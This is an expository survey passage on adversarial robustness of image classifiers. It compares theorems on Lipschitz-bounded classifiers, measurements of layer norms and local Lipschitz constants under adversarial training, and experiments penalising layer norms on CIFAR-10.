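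Adding the spike at m to one of these scores raises its Lipschitz constant about a hundredfold, from at most 9.4 to at least 990, but changes no score within 0.1 of any CIFAR-10 training image. The classifier's margins on the training images and its predictions around them stay the same, so its robustness does too.

Huster and colleagues had already published a similar result for two classes in 2018. If training points with different labels are more than c apart, their Proposition 1 gives a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c whose sign is correct for every perturbation smaller than c/2. The function equals 1 at every positive example and −1 at every negative one, changes linearly to 0 at a distance of c/2 from the nearest example, and is 0 beyond that. If we take c = 0.392 and drop the 5% of CIFAR-10 images that have a closer neighbour from another class, such a function would correctly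 classify the remaining 95% under any perturbation smaller than 0.196, about six times the usual radius of 8/255.

We need another theorem to show that networks with small Lipschitz constants can approximate these functions. The universal approximation theorem behind Theorem 2 isn't enough, because the constructions behind such theorems typically involve large Lipschitz constants, as Anil and colleagues point out. Their own theorem on GroupSort networks is enough. It shows that when distances between inputs are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, these networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1, even if every weight matrix has an ℓ∞ norm of 1.

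Suppose we approximate each class's distance function for the CIFAR-10 training set to within 0.01, without dividing by r, and run the ten networks side by side. The combined network still has ℓ∞ norms of 1 throughout. At every training image, the correct class leads by at least 0.212 − 0.02 = 0.192. Moving the input shrinks this lead by at most twice the distance moved, so the network is provably robust at these images up to a radius of 0.096, which is larger than 8/255 ≈ 0.031. Robustness at 8/255 is therefore compatible with layer norms of 1. It is also compatible with arbitrarily large norms, because adding useless units can raise any norm without changing the function.

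Anil and colleagues left open whether the same is true when the *spectral* norms are limited, but they had found no function that such networks failed to approximate in practice. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) extends the theory to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. For d inputs, hidden layers of d + 3 units are enough to approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded domain.

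### Can a constant of 1 fit any decision boundary?

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not reduce a classifier's expressive power. Part of their argument is that dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions.

Their Proposition 1 goes further. If a classifier assigns one of two labels to every point of a set X, and the points with each label form a closed set, then there is a function f with Lipschitz constant 1 whose sign agrees with the classifier on all of X and whose slope is exactly 1 almost everywhere.

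The function is the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is the set of points equally far from both labels. It is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. For a classifier that separates the inside of the unit circle from the outside, it is 1 − ‖x‖. If two points are on the same side of a boundary, their distances to it can't differ by more than the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most the length of that line. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, however jagged the boundary is. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with constant 1 to reproduce the signed distance to an approximation of the Koch snowflake, a fractal curve.

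Because of the condition about closed sets, the proposition doesn't apply to a classifier that labels every possible image and uses both labels. The cube of all images is connected, so two disjoint closed sets can't cover it unless one of them is empty. The proposition applies if X leaves a gap between the classes. Béthune and colleagues also assume that X is closed and bounded, so the gap must have some minimum width. This is the earlier separation assumption without a stated radius. To imitate an ordinary classifier, they remove inputs near its boundary, and the part removed can be as small as we like.

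Unlike the rescaled network, the signed distance also has an exact margin certificate, because |f(x)| is the distance to the boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction. If any two-class classifier is robust at radius ε on some data, its decision boundary is at least ε from every data point, even if its global Lipschitz constant is a million. The signed distance to that boundary therefore gives the same predictions with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and scores of at least ε in absolute value.

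So every robust decision rule for two classes has a score function with a small constant relative to its margins, even if the network that implements the rule is extremely steep. But computing the signed distance for one image requires finding the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly, which is the problem that certificates are meant to avoid.

### The 1/x example

Liang and Huang's example of fitting 1/x is a regression problem, in which the output has to equal a particular number. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1, 1/x falls from 2 to 1. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 can change by at most 0.5 over that interval, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one end.

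Béthune and colleagues argue that limiting the Lipschitz constant restricts regression but not classification. For example, if the task is to decide whether 1/x is above 1.5 for positive x, the signed distance to the boundary is 2/3 − x. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, classifies every x correctly, and shows exactly how far x can move before the answer changes.

The example does apply to Liang and Huang's theoretical classifier, which has to output the number of the correct class. With ten classes, its output must be below 1.5 for images of class 1 and above 9.5 for images of class 10. If two such images are 0.212 apart, its Lipschitz constant is more than 8/0.212, or about 38. Ordinary classifiers compare logits, which don't have to reach particular values.

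### What existence proofs leave out

None of these theorems guarantees that training will find the classifier. Huster and colleagues warn that the existence of their function does not show how easy it is to learn one that works on new examples, and that their own would probably generalise poorly. It outputs 0, which means no prediction, for any new image that is more than c/2 from every training image.

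Separation and a small Lipschitz constant don't determine the labels of unseen images. Consider the images in which each of the 3,072 values is either 0 or 1. There are about 10⁹²⁵ of them, and any two are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart. However we label them, even by tossing a coin, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 2 can score each image +1 or −1 to match its label and classify it robustly at any radius below 0.5. The labels of a billion of these images therefore don't help us predict the label of another, unless we know more about the labels than that a robust classifier can fit them.

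Béthune and colleagues have a general result on learnability. They consider functions with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1 that make a prediction only if the score is at least m in size. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way, and learning theory uses it to calculate how many training examples are enough. With n inputs, it is at most

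(3/m)ⁿ · (volume of the input region) / (volume of the unit ball)

This bound is finite and doesn't depend on the size of the network, so Béthune and colleagues conclude that such a network can be made arbitrarily large without risking overfitting, if m is chosen well. For images the bound is too large to be of much use, because it grows exponentially with n. They also trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. This is good evidence that such networks can fit difficult boundaries, but it also shows that a constant of 1 doesn't by itself prevent memorisation.

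The training objective can also produce a different classifier from the one that the theorems prove exists. One natural objective is to maximise the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified examples. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, every function that maximises this average has an error rate close to 50%, because a large gain in radius on some examples can outweigh mistakes on others.

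The theorems also leave open how large the networks must be. Kidger and Lyons chose not to work out how many layers their construction needs. The distance-based classifier for the CIFAR-10 training set holds what amounts to a copy of that set in its weights and compares each input with all 50,000 images, value by value, which takes about 150 million subtractions.

The theorems concern every image that could occur, while the measured distances come from finite samples. As a dataset grows, the smallest distance between classes can shrink but not increase. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs must be rare because they found none between the test and training sets. For CIFAR-10, the absence of such pairs among 10,000 test images suggests that fewer than about 0.03% of new images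 lie within 2ε of a training image from another class.

Even that is weaker than it may seem, because the theorem's classifier measures the distance to the nearest possible image of each class, which is zero for the correct class. A classifier built from training images can only measure the distance to the nearest training image of each class. If a new cat picture is 0.3 from the nearest dog in the training set and 0.4 from the nearest cat, the classifier calls it a dog even though it is well separated from the dogs.

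## What adversarial training does to layer norms and local Lipschitz constants

For separated data, a robust classifier can have a very small or a very large Lipschitz constant, so we have to measure trained networks to find out which kind adversarial training produces. The measurements so far suggest that robust networks have layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks, but much smaller local Lipschitz constants near the data.

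### The layer norms of robust networks

Liang and Huang trained four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10: VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF. They gave each of them plain training, PGD training and two other kinds of adversarial training:

- Adversarial logit pairing also penalises the distance between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version.
- TRADES adds the loss on the unaltered image to a penalty on how far an attack can shift the predicted probabilities. A number β sets the weight of the penalty.

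They then computed the ℓ∞ norm of every layer and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, runs several attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. It needs no tuning, so a badly chosen setting is less likely to inflate the measured accuracy.

Liang and Huang found that the robust networks had layer norms "comparable or even larger" than the plain ones. In the main text, they compare the distribution of norms in each network and name ResNet and SENet as the clearest cases. In the appendix, they compare corresponding layers one by one and report much larger norms in RegNet and SENet. The two lists may differ because a few layers with very large norms can stretch a distribution without affecting most of the layer-by-layer comparisons. The safest reading is that adversarial training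 didn't produce clearly smaller norms in any of the four architectures, and produced much larger ones in at least one.

On their poster, Liang and Huang write that their theories and experiments "refute" the argument that large norms are bad for robustness. The experiment is evidence against the claim that a robust network must have smaller layer norms than a fragile one, but it doesn't show whether the same networks would have been more robust with smaller norms. They might have been, since *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) reports a consistent gain from adding a norm penalty to adversarial training. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) also combines the two methods, to make robustness carry over better to new images.

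### What else could make the norms larger

Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights in the convolutional layer before it, so the layer's norm depends on how the network was trained as well as on what it computes. Liang and Huang measured the layers without folding batch normalisation into them, so a difference in learning rate could produce a difference in the norms. Their robust networks started with a learning rate of 0.1, while the plain networks in their earlier experiments started at 0.01. Liang and Huang don't make clear whether they retrained the plain networks at 0.1 for this comparison.

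To see why this matters, consider the weights of one channel just before batch normalisation. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along the weight vector. A gradient step is therefore at right angles to the vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem it makes the vector longer. Let r be the length of the vector, η the learning rate and g the length that the gradient would have if r were 1. At length r the gradient is g/r, so each step changes the squared length from r² to

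r² + η²g²/r²

After many steps, r is roughly proportional to √η if nothing else differs. A learning rate ten times higher would then make the norm of the weights about 3.2 times larger without making the network steeper. Momentum complicates this calculation and weight decay counteracts the growth, but the effect could account for much of a difference in raw norms.

The weights of robust networks could grow more even at the same learning rate. An ordinary network soon fits its training images almost perfectly, and its gradients become tiny. Adversarial examples are harder to fit, so the gradients stay larger for longer and the weights keep growing.

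The comparison has other limits. The robust networks might have larger ℓ∞ norms but smaller spectral norms, since the two norms can rank layers in opposite orders. Rescaling between layers can also change individual layers' norms without changing the product bound.

We should be more cautious about the networks trained with logit pairing, because Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye showed in 2018 that a stronger attack almost completely defeated the original ImageNet version of the method. AutoAttack gives some protection against overestimating robustness because of a weak attack. If we leave these networks out, the comparison still includes PGD training and TRADES.

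Despite these problems, a robust network with large raw layer norms is a counterexample to the claim that robust networks need small ones, whatever made the norms large. A defender of small norms could reply that only the folded norms matter, and the comparison doesn't test whether those need to be small. It also can't show that adversarial training itself raises the norms unless the plain networks were trained with the same learning rate.

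### Local constants under each training method

Yang and colleagues measured steepness around the data instead. For each test image x, they searched the ball of radius ε for the altered image x′ with the largest value of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

where f(x) is the vector of class scores. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the scores. The search took 10 steps, in the same way as a PGD attack, and Yang and colleagues averaged the results over the test images. Since a search can miss the steepest place, these are estimates from below.

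On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), they found:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
| PGD training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 23.8 |
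| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 84.6% | 40.9% | 23.2 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22.4 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 85.1% | 39.6% | 20.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

The gradient penalty discourages steepness at the training images, and the local linearity penalty discourages curvature around them. Robust self-training minimises a combination of the ordinary and adversarial losses, with λ as the weight on the adversarial loss. It normally uses unlabelled images too, but Yang and colleagues left these out to make the comparison fair.

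PGD training made the local Lipschitz constant 16 times smaller than ordinary training did, and TRADES with β = 6 made it 33 times smaller. Multiplying the constant by the attack radius gives the total amount by which an attacker could change the ten class scores. On an average image, this is about 13 in the ordinary network, 0.8 in the PGD-trained network and 0.4 in the TRADES network. The margin can't shrink by more than this total, so a margin of 1 would normally be safe in the two adversarially trained networks but not in the ordinary one.

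These figures date from 2020 and aren't the best that adversarial training can do. Yang and colleagues weren't aiming for the highest accuracy, and a 10-step PGD attack is fairly weak. Liang and Huang cite 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack as the state of the art around that time. The large gap in steepness between ordinary and robust networks is more informative here than the exact accuracies.

### Why the ranking is imperfect

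Yang and colleagues describe local Lipschitzness as "mostly correlated" with robust accuracy. The correlation comes largely from the contrast between ordinary and adversarial training, and it can disappear or reverse among the robust networks. Across TRADES with β = 1, PGD training and the three versions of robust self-training, in that order, the local constant falls from 28.0 to 20.7, but robust accuracy also falls, from 43.7% to 39.6%.

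The gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 gave almost the same average local Lipschitz constant, about 28, but robust accuracies of 21.3% and 43.7%. Clean accuracy differed by only four points, so it explains little of this gap. The most likely explanation is that the gradient-penalty network had smaller margins, though Yang and colleagues don't report margins. The average can also hide differences between images, since a network with a constant of 28 around every image has the same average as one with 0 around half of them and 56 around the rest.

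On Restricted ImageNet, with ε = 0.005, two networks with nearly the same robust accuracy had different local Lipschitz constants. Robust self-training with λ = 0.5 reached 79.2% with a constant of 452, and TRADES with β = 1 reached 79.9% with a constant of 2,145, almost five times as large. The TRADES network must have had larger margins, or been steep mostly in directions that did not change the predicted class.

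Lowering the local constant can also reduce robust accuracy. For a small MNIST network, raising β from 1 to 6 in TRADES cut the constant from 9.7 to 2.9, but robust accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Accuracy on unaltered digits also fell, from 99.3% to 97.5%, and an image that the network misclassifies before any attack can't count as robust.

The local constant is a better guide when the training method stays the same. Yang and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They did this for PGD training, robust self-training with λ = 2, and TRADES with β = 3 and β = 6, on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. In all eight cases, robust accuracy rose if the constant fell and fell if the constant rose:

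| | Local constant without → with dropout | Robust accuracy without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD training | 16.5 → 11.7 | 54.2% → 57.9% |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 5.2 → 3.3 | 58.1% → 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 26.2 → 31.6 | 43.5% → 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 48.6% → 52.3% |

A plausible reason is that the loss influences how large the scores become. Two networks trained with the same loss are more likely to have scores on a similar scale, so their Lipschitz constants are easier to compare. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues that a network's Lipschitz constant is meaningful only through how it affects the loss's distribution of penalties over the training data.

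Dropout probably helped by reducing overfitting, which is severe in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network correctly classified about 93% of training images under attack but only 43.5% of test images.

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) found that wider networks had larger local constants during adversarial training. It measured the local constant as the largest gradient of the loss in the ball around each image. The paper also derives a constant proportional to the square root of the width. Its measurements are based on the loss, while Yang and colleagues use the class scores, so the numbers from the two papers aren't comparable.

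### Adversarial training as a penalty on local steepness

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) that, under certain conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing the network's steepness at each training image, which helps explain why local constants fall.

They consider a form of adversarial training that minimises

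ordinary loss + λ · max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the attack radius ε. Logit pairing uses a similar penalty. Suppose that no ReLU unit switches on or off anywhere in the ball around x. Then the network is linear there, and f(x + δ) − f(x) is exactly J(x) · δ, where J(x) is the matrix of the linear map at x. The largest possible change is ε times the operator norm of J(x), so training minimises

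ordinary loss + λ · ε · ‖J(x)‖

In this situation, ‖J(x)‖ is also the local Lipschitz constant of the logits in the ball.

The theorem goes further and shows that PGD searches for the worst perturbation in the same way that power iteration searches for the operator norm. If we use the ℓ2 norm for both inputs and outputs, one round of PGD works like this:

1. Run the perturbed image through the network. The logits change by J(x) · δ.
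2. Backpropagate this change, which multiplies it by the transpose of J(x). The result is the direction in which δ should move.
3. Take a step in that direction and pull the result back inside the attack radius. If the step is infinitely large, the old δ no longer matters, and the new one is simply the direction from step 2 with length ε.

For example, if J(x) multiplies one input by 3 and another by 1, a perturbation that starts in the direction (1, 1) moves to (9, 1) and then (81, 1), approaching the direction that J(x) stretches most.

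Roth and colleagues prove the result for any choice of ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm on the input and on the output. For some combinations, such as ℓ∞ on the input and ℓ2 on the output, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard. The two procedures still follow the same steps in those cases, but neither is guaranteed to reach the maximum.

Ordinary PGD training doesn't meet all the conditions. Its steps are finite, though Roth and colleagues found that robustness levelled off as they increased the step size. It also uses cross-entropy instead of the distance between logits, so the attack moves the logits in directions that raise the loss, while the operator norm measures change in any direction. A network can therefore do well in PGD training and still be steep in harmless directions, such as those that raise the correct logit.

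The condition that no unit switches is the most restrictive, since a ball of normal size contains many switching points. The argument only requires J(x) to stay roughly constant. Roth and colleagues checked this by comparing the real output with the linear prediction at increasing distances from test images. The prediction was accurate throughout the training ball in adversarially trained networks but much less accurate in ordinary ones, so the equivalence is probably weakest early in training and improves as the network becomes flatter.

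### Testing the equivalence

If the theorem describes real training, a penalty on ‖J(x)‖ should produce much the same network as adversarial training. Roth and colleagues tested this with a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, a penalty on ‖J(x)‖ at the training images, and a penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. They set the strength of each penalty to roughly match the clean accuracy of adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 83.6% for adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks, 84.6% for the penalty on ‖J(x)‖, 81.5% for the penalty on the weights, and 93.5% for ordinary training.

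They then computed the singular values of J(x), the Jacobian of the part of the network before its last layer, using 200 test images and their adversarial versions. Adversarial training and the penalty on ‖J(x)‖ both made the singular values much smaller, and the two networks were equally robust at every attack radius tested. A much larger network, WRN-28-10, gave the same result. The penalty on the weights had almost no effect on the singular values and added little robustness.

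This last result supports Liang and Huang's view that layer norms are the wrong thing to control, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the seven-layer network used batch normalisation, which can undo a reduction in the weights. The penalty had some effect, since clean accuracy fell by 12 points, but the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if Roth and colleagues had penalised the folded norms.

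Adversarial perturbations also lined up closely with the directions that the Jacobian stretches most. Roth and colleagues argue that this is why training against single-step attacks fails to protect a network from stronger ones. In their account, one step is only one round of power iteration, which isn't enough to find the worst direction. But Wong and Rice used single-step training with random starting points, and their network had 45% robust accuracy against PGD, so a poor approximation of the worst direction can evidently be good enough for training.

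### Flat near the data, with large layer norms

Roth and colleagues say that their theorem "confirms the long-standing argument" connecting adversarial examples to a network's spectral properties. This is compatible with Liang and Huang's findings because the two papers are about different matrices. Liang and Huang measured the norm of each layer's matrix. The theorem concerns J(x), which combines all the layers, and applies only at the training images. Training can reduce the norm of J(x) by changing which units are active or how the layers' matrices align with one another, without reducing any single layer's norm.

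A robust MNIST network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* shows how this can happen. After adversarial training, only three filters in its first convolutional layer were still nonzero, and they acted as thresholds on pixel brightness. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), so a threshold in between can remove a perturbation almost completely.

Here is a simplified version for one pixel x:

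5 · ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5 · ReLU(x − 0.6)

This function is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises to 1 at x = 0.6 and then stays there. An attacker with radius 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and neither changes the output. We can compare it with a function that passes the pixel through unchanged:

| | Pixel unchanged | Pixel with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Product of ℓ∞ layer norms | 1 | 10 |
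| Global Lipschitz constant | 1 | 5 |
| Local constant around black and white pixels | 1 | 0 |

Both ReLU units are inactive around a black pixel, and around a white pixel both are active but their slopes cancel. If a classifier adds up 100 such pixels with weights of 1 or −1, the attacker can move its score by 30, but adding the thresholds prevents any change. Adversarial training favours the thresholds, and so does a penalty on ‖J(x)‖. A penalty on layer norms discourages them because it depends only on the norms, whose product the thresholds raise from 1 to 10.

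Adversarial training also seems to leave the network largely unchanged away from the data. Roth and colleagues added random noise to test images and found that a much larger share of ReLU units stayed in the same state after adversarial training than after ordinary training. For random inputs that didn't resemble images, adversarial training made no difference to this share. The global Lipschitz constant, which covers these inputs too, can therefore stay large.

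Robustness at a larger radius can even require a larger global Lipschitz constant. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so giving them scores of 1 and −1 requires a constant of at least 9.4. If the classifier must also keep those scores throughout a ball of radius 8/255 around each image, the scores have only 0.149 left in which to change, so the constant must be at least 13.4. At a radius of 0.1, the remaining distance is 0.012 and the constant must be at least 167. Training in practice doesn't require the scores to be exactly constant within each ball, but it pushes them in that direction.

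*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found a similar pattern. In the paper's theoretical model, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rises with the attack radius, the difficulty of the training examples, and how well the network fits them. In the experiments, an *upper* bound on the constant rose during adversarial training in every case, and much faster when the training images were hard.

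The paper treats the rising constant as a sign that the network becomes more vulnerable late in training. That may be true for test images, since adversarially trained networks often overfit, but a global bound can't show it. The bound would also rise if the network became flatter around each image and steeper between images, as in the calculation for the two closest images.

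## What happens to robustness when layer norms are penalised

An adversarially trained network can be robust even though its layer norms are large, but it might have been more robust with smaller ones. A direct test is to penalise the norms during training and then attack the trained network. When Liang and Huang tried this, most penalties either made little difference to robustness or reduced it. Other researchers have had better results with different penalties, networks and attacks.

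### Three ways to reduce the norms

Luo and colleagues group methods for limiting Lipschitz constants by whether they act on a network's weights, gradients, activations or class margins. Liang and Huang compared three methods that act on weights.

Weight decay is the oldest and most common. It adds the squared weights to the loss,

loss + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

so each training step shrinks every weight by the same small proportion, the learning rate times λ.

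Singular value clipping, by Sedghi, Gupta and Long, lowers every singular value above a chosen limit to that limit and leaves the rest unchanged. If a layer has singular values 10, 2 and 1, clipping at 3 changes them to 3, 2 and 1. Weight decay can also bring the largest down to 3, but if it acts alone, it shrinks the other two to 0.6 and 0.3.

Norm decay is Liang and Huang's own method. It adds the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the N convolutional and fully connected layers to the loss:

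loss + β · (‖W₁‖ + … + ‖W_N‖) / N

Only the weights in the row with the largest absolute sum affect a layer's ℓ∞ norm. In a layer with rows (1, −2) and (−1, 4), the absolute sums are 3 and 5, so the gradient of the norm is zero for both weights in the first row, −1 for the weight −1, and +1 for the weight 4. A training step moves against the gradient, so norm decay pulls both weights in the second row towards zero at the same speed, regardless of their size. In a convolutional layer with 3×3 kernels, 256 input channels and 512 output channels, the gradient is nonzero for at most 2,304 of about 1.2 million weights.

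Once the second row's sum drops below 3, the first row has the larger sum and the gradient jumps to a different set of weights. Liang and Huang smooth these jumps with momentum. At each step the algorithm:

1. computes g, the gradient of the ordinary loss;
2. computes p, the gradient of the layer norms, made up of +1, −1 and 0;
3. updates a running average, h ← γ · h + (1 − γ) · p;
4. updates the weights using g + (β/N) · h.

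They set γ to 0.5, so a row that has just stopped being the largest keeps half of its former pull at the next step, then a quarter. Their code uses a slight variant that halves h and then copies the new nonzero entries into it, so the current largest row gets its full pull at once.

A strength of 0.01 has different effects in weight decay and norm decay, because weight decay acts on all the weights at every step, in proportion to their size, while norm decay applies a constant pull to a few of them.

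### The tests on CIFAR-10

Liang and Huang trained VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, without adversarial training, and attacked them with AutoAttack. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and even at 4/255, every network trained with one of these methods had a robust accuracy of practically zero. To see any differences, Liang and Huang had to reduce the radius to 1/255, which lets an attacker change each pixel value by a single level.

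At that radius, they found the following clean and robust accuracies, in percent:

| Method | VGG | ResNet | SENet | RegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 / 60.2 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 91.8 / 34.8 |
| Weight decay, 0.01 | 91.6 / 56.3 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.6 / 23.7 |
| ℓ1 norm decay, 0.01 | 88.1 / 56.5 | 92.5 / 24.5 | 92.3 / 33.6 | 93.7 / 29.2 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay, 0.01 | 91.8 / 56.9 | 93.0 / 20.0 | 93.0 / 28.6 | 93.4 / 23.2 |
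| Clipping at 1.5 | 90.0 / 54.1 | 94.2 / 43.2 | 93.8 / 35.2 | 93.0 / 29.0 |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 85.9 / 55.1 | 91.9 / 44.1 | 90.4 / 31.6 | 91.8 / 28.5 |

At a strength of 0.01, weight decay and both kinds of norm decay lowered robust accuracy in all four networks, by between 2 and 17 percentage points. Weight decay also raised clean accuracy in all four, so the networks didn't lose robustness by becoming worse at the task overall. ℓ∞ norm decay nearly halved ResNet's robust accuracy, a larger drop than the "slight" one Liang and Huang describe.

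Clipping had a different effect. It raised ResNet's robust accuracy at four of the five limits tested but lowered VGG's and RegNet's at every limit. It helped SENet only at the loosest limit, 2.0.

The strictest settings, reported only in the appendix, complicate Liang and Huang's conclusion that robustness falls as the norms get smaller. ResNet reached its highest robust accuracy, 44.1%, with clipping at 0.1. SENet reached its highest, 42.3%, with ℓ1 norm decay at a strength of 0.1, although its clean accuracy fell to 78.0%. Most of the other very strong penalties did serious harm. Weight decay of 0.1 reduced clean accuracy to between 10% and 53%, so those networks had barely learned the task.

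The overall effect was mixed. Excluding the strictest settings, 22 of the 64 combinations of network, method and strength had higher robust accuracy than the plain network, and 42 had lower. Strong penalties (0.01 and 0.1) on the ℓ1 norm, the ℓ∞ norm or the weights lowered robust accuracy in 22 of 24 cases.

### How much could be chance?

Liang and Huang report one figure for each setting, with no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. Two networks trained with the same settings can differ in robust accuracy because their initial weights and the order of their training images are random.

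The weakest penalties give a rough idea of this variation. With batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.00001 would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 3% over all of training, so training with it almost repeats the plain run. Yet with this penalty, ResNet's robust accuracy was 3.9 points higher and RegNet's was 3.8 points lower. Differences of about 4 points may therefore be due to chance.

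By this standard, most of the small gains and losses are weak evidence of any effect. ResNet's gain of 6.2 points from clipping at 1.5 suggests a benefit, but clipping at 0.5 lost 1.8 points, while limits on either side of 0.5 produced gains. The evidence that penalties of 0.01 do harm is stronger, because several of the losses are far larger than 4 points and chance alone would be unlikely to lower robust accuracy in all twelve cases.

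### Batch normalisation and the limit of 5

All these methods act on convolutional and fully connected layers but not on batch normalisation. Its factors γ/σ can grow to offset the smaller weights, as they did in some of Liang and Huang's runs.

Even when a penalty doesn't limit what the network can compute, it can change how the network learns. If a penalty shrinks a weight vector that feeds into batch normalisation to a third of its length, its gradient becomes three times larger, and a step of a given size turns it three times as far. Each gradient step therefore turns it about nine times as far, much as a higher learning rate would. Some of the loss of robustness may come from this change in training rather than from the smaller norms themselves.

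Liang and Huang tried to close the loophole by projecting the norms of the batch-normalisation layers to 5 after each step of norm decay. They had found norm decay itself too weak to control these layers. With the projection, all the norms stayed under control during training, but robust accuracy did not consistently improve. At a strength of 0.01, it changed as follows:

| Robust accuracy (%) | VGG | ResNet | SENet | RegNet |
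|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm decay | 56.5 | 24.5 | 33.6 | 29.2 |
| ℓ1 norm decay with projection | 43.5 | 9.6 | 18.9 | 27.6 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay | 56.9 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 23.2 |
| ℓ∞ norm decay with projection | 57.3 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 16.8 |

With ℓ1 norm decay and the projection, ResNet's clean accuracy was only 10.4%, about what guessing would give, probably because the signal became too weak as it passed through the network. If the penalty reduces a channel's standard deviation to 0.01 and batch normalisation can multiply it by at most 5, the channel's output has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, and the next layer weakens the signal further.

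Weaker penalties harmed robustness less. At a strength of 0.0001, the projection raised robust accuracy in five of eight cases and lowered it in three, by up to about 5 points in either direction. VGG reached 64.9% with the ℓ1 version, its highest in any of the tests.

These results show that uncontrolled batch normalisation isn't the only reason norm decay fails to help. They don't show what happens when a network's product bound is small. Twenty batch-normalisation layers, each with a norm of 5, together multiply the bound by about 10¹⁴, so it guarantees nothing unless the convolutional norms are small enough to offset this.

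### Do penalties prevent smoother solutions?

Liang and Huang suggest that small layer norms limit how smooth a network can be near the data. Without a limit on the weights, training can reach more networks, and some of these may fit the images equally well with smaller local Lipschitz constants. When a penalty rules those out, the trained network may have to be steeper around the data to keep its clean accuracy, which training rewards.

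The first half of this argument is sound in principle, since penalising layer norms discourages the steep thresholds that can make a network flat around black and white pixels. But ordinary training rewards flatness around the images only to the extent that it helps fit them, so training won't necessarily produce the smoother networks that are available. The plain networks in these tests were hardly smooth, since small perturbations made them misclassify images too.

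Batch normalisation is another difficulty for the explanation, because with it, penalising the weights alone rules out hardly any functions. The explanation fits the runs with the projection better, because there the penalty does restrict the network. Those runs had some of the worst results, but in several of them the network also failed to learn, so the poor results could reflect a general loss of accuracy rather than a loss of local smoothness.

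Liang and Huang didn't report local Lipschitz constants or margins for the penalised networks, which would have tested their explanation directly. If their explanation is right, the ResNet with ℓ∞ norm decay should be steeper around the test images, relative to its margins, than the plain ResNet. Its lower robust accuracy makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because a network can also lose robustness if more of its steep directions lead towards a wrong class, even when its steepest slope stays the same.

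They also note that robust accuracy typically fell when clean accuracy rose. They don't regard this trade-off as unavoidable, because the classes in CIFAR-10 are separated. In their own experiments, clipping at 1.5 was an exception that improved both clean and robust accuracy for ResNet.

### Parseval networks and spectral penalties

Some of the favourable evidence is older. Cisse and colleagues attacked wide residual networks with the fast gradient sign method and measured the size of the attack by its signal-to-noise ratio. At 40 decibels the perturbation is 1% as long as the image vector, and at 33 decibels it is 2.2% as long. Without adversarial training, they found these accuracies:

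| | Clean | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.7% | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.7% | 55.4% | 41.2% |

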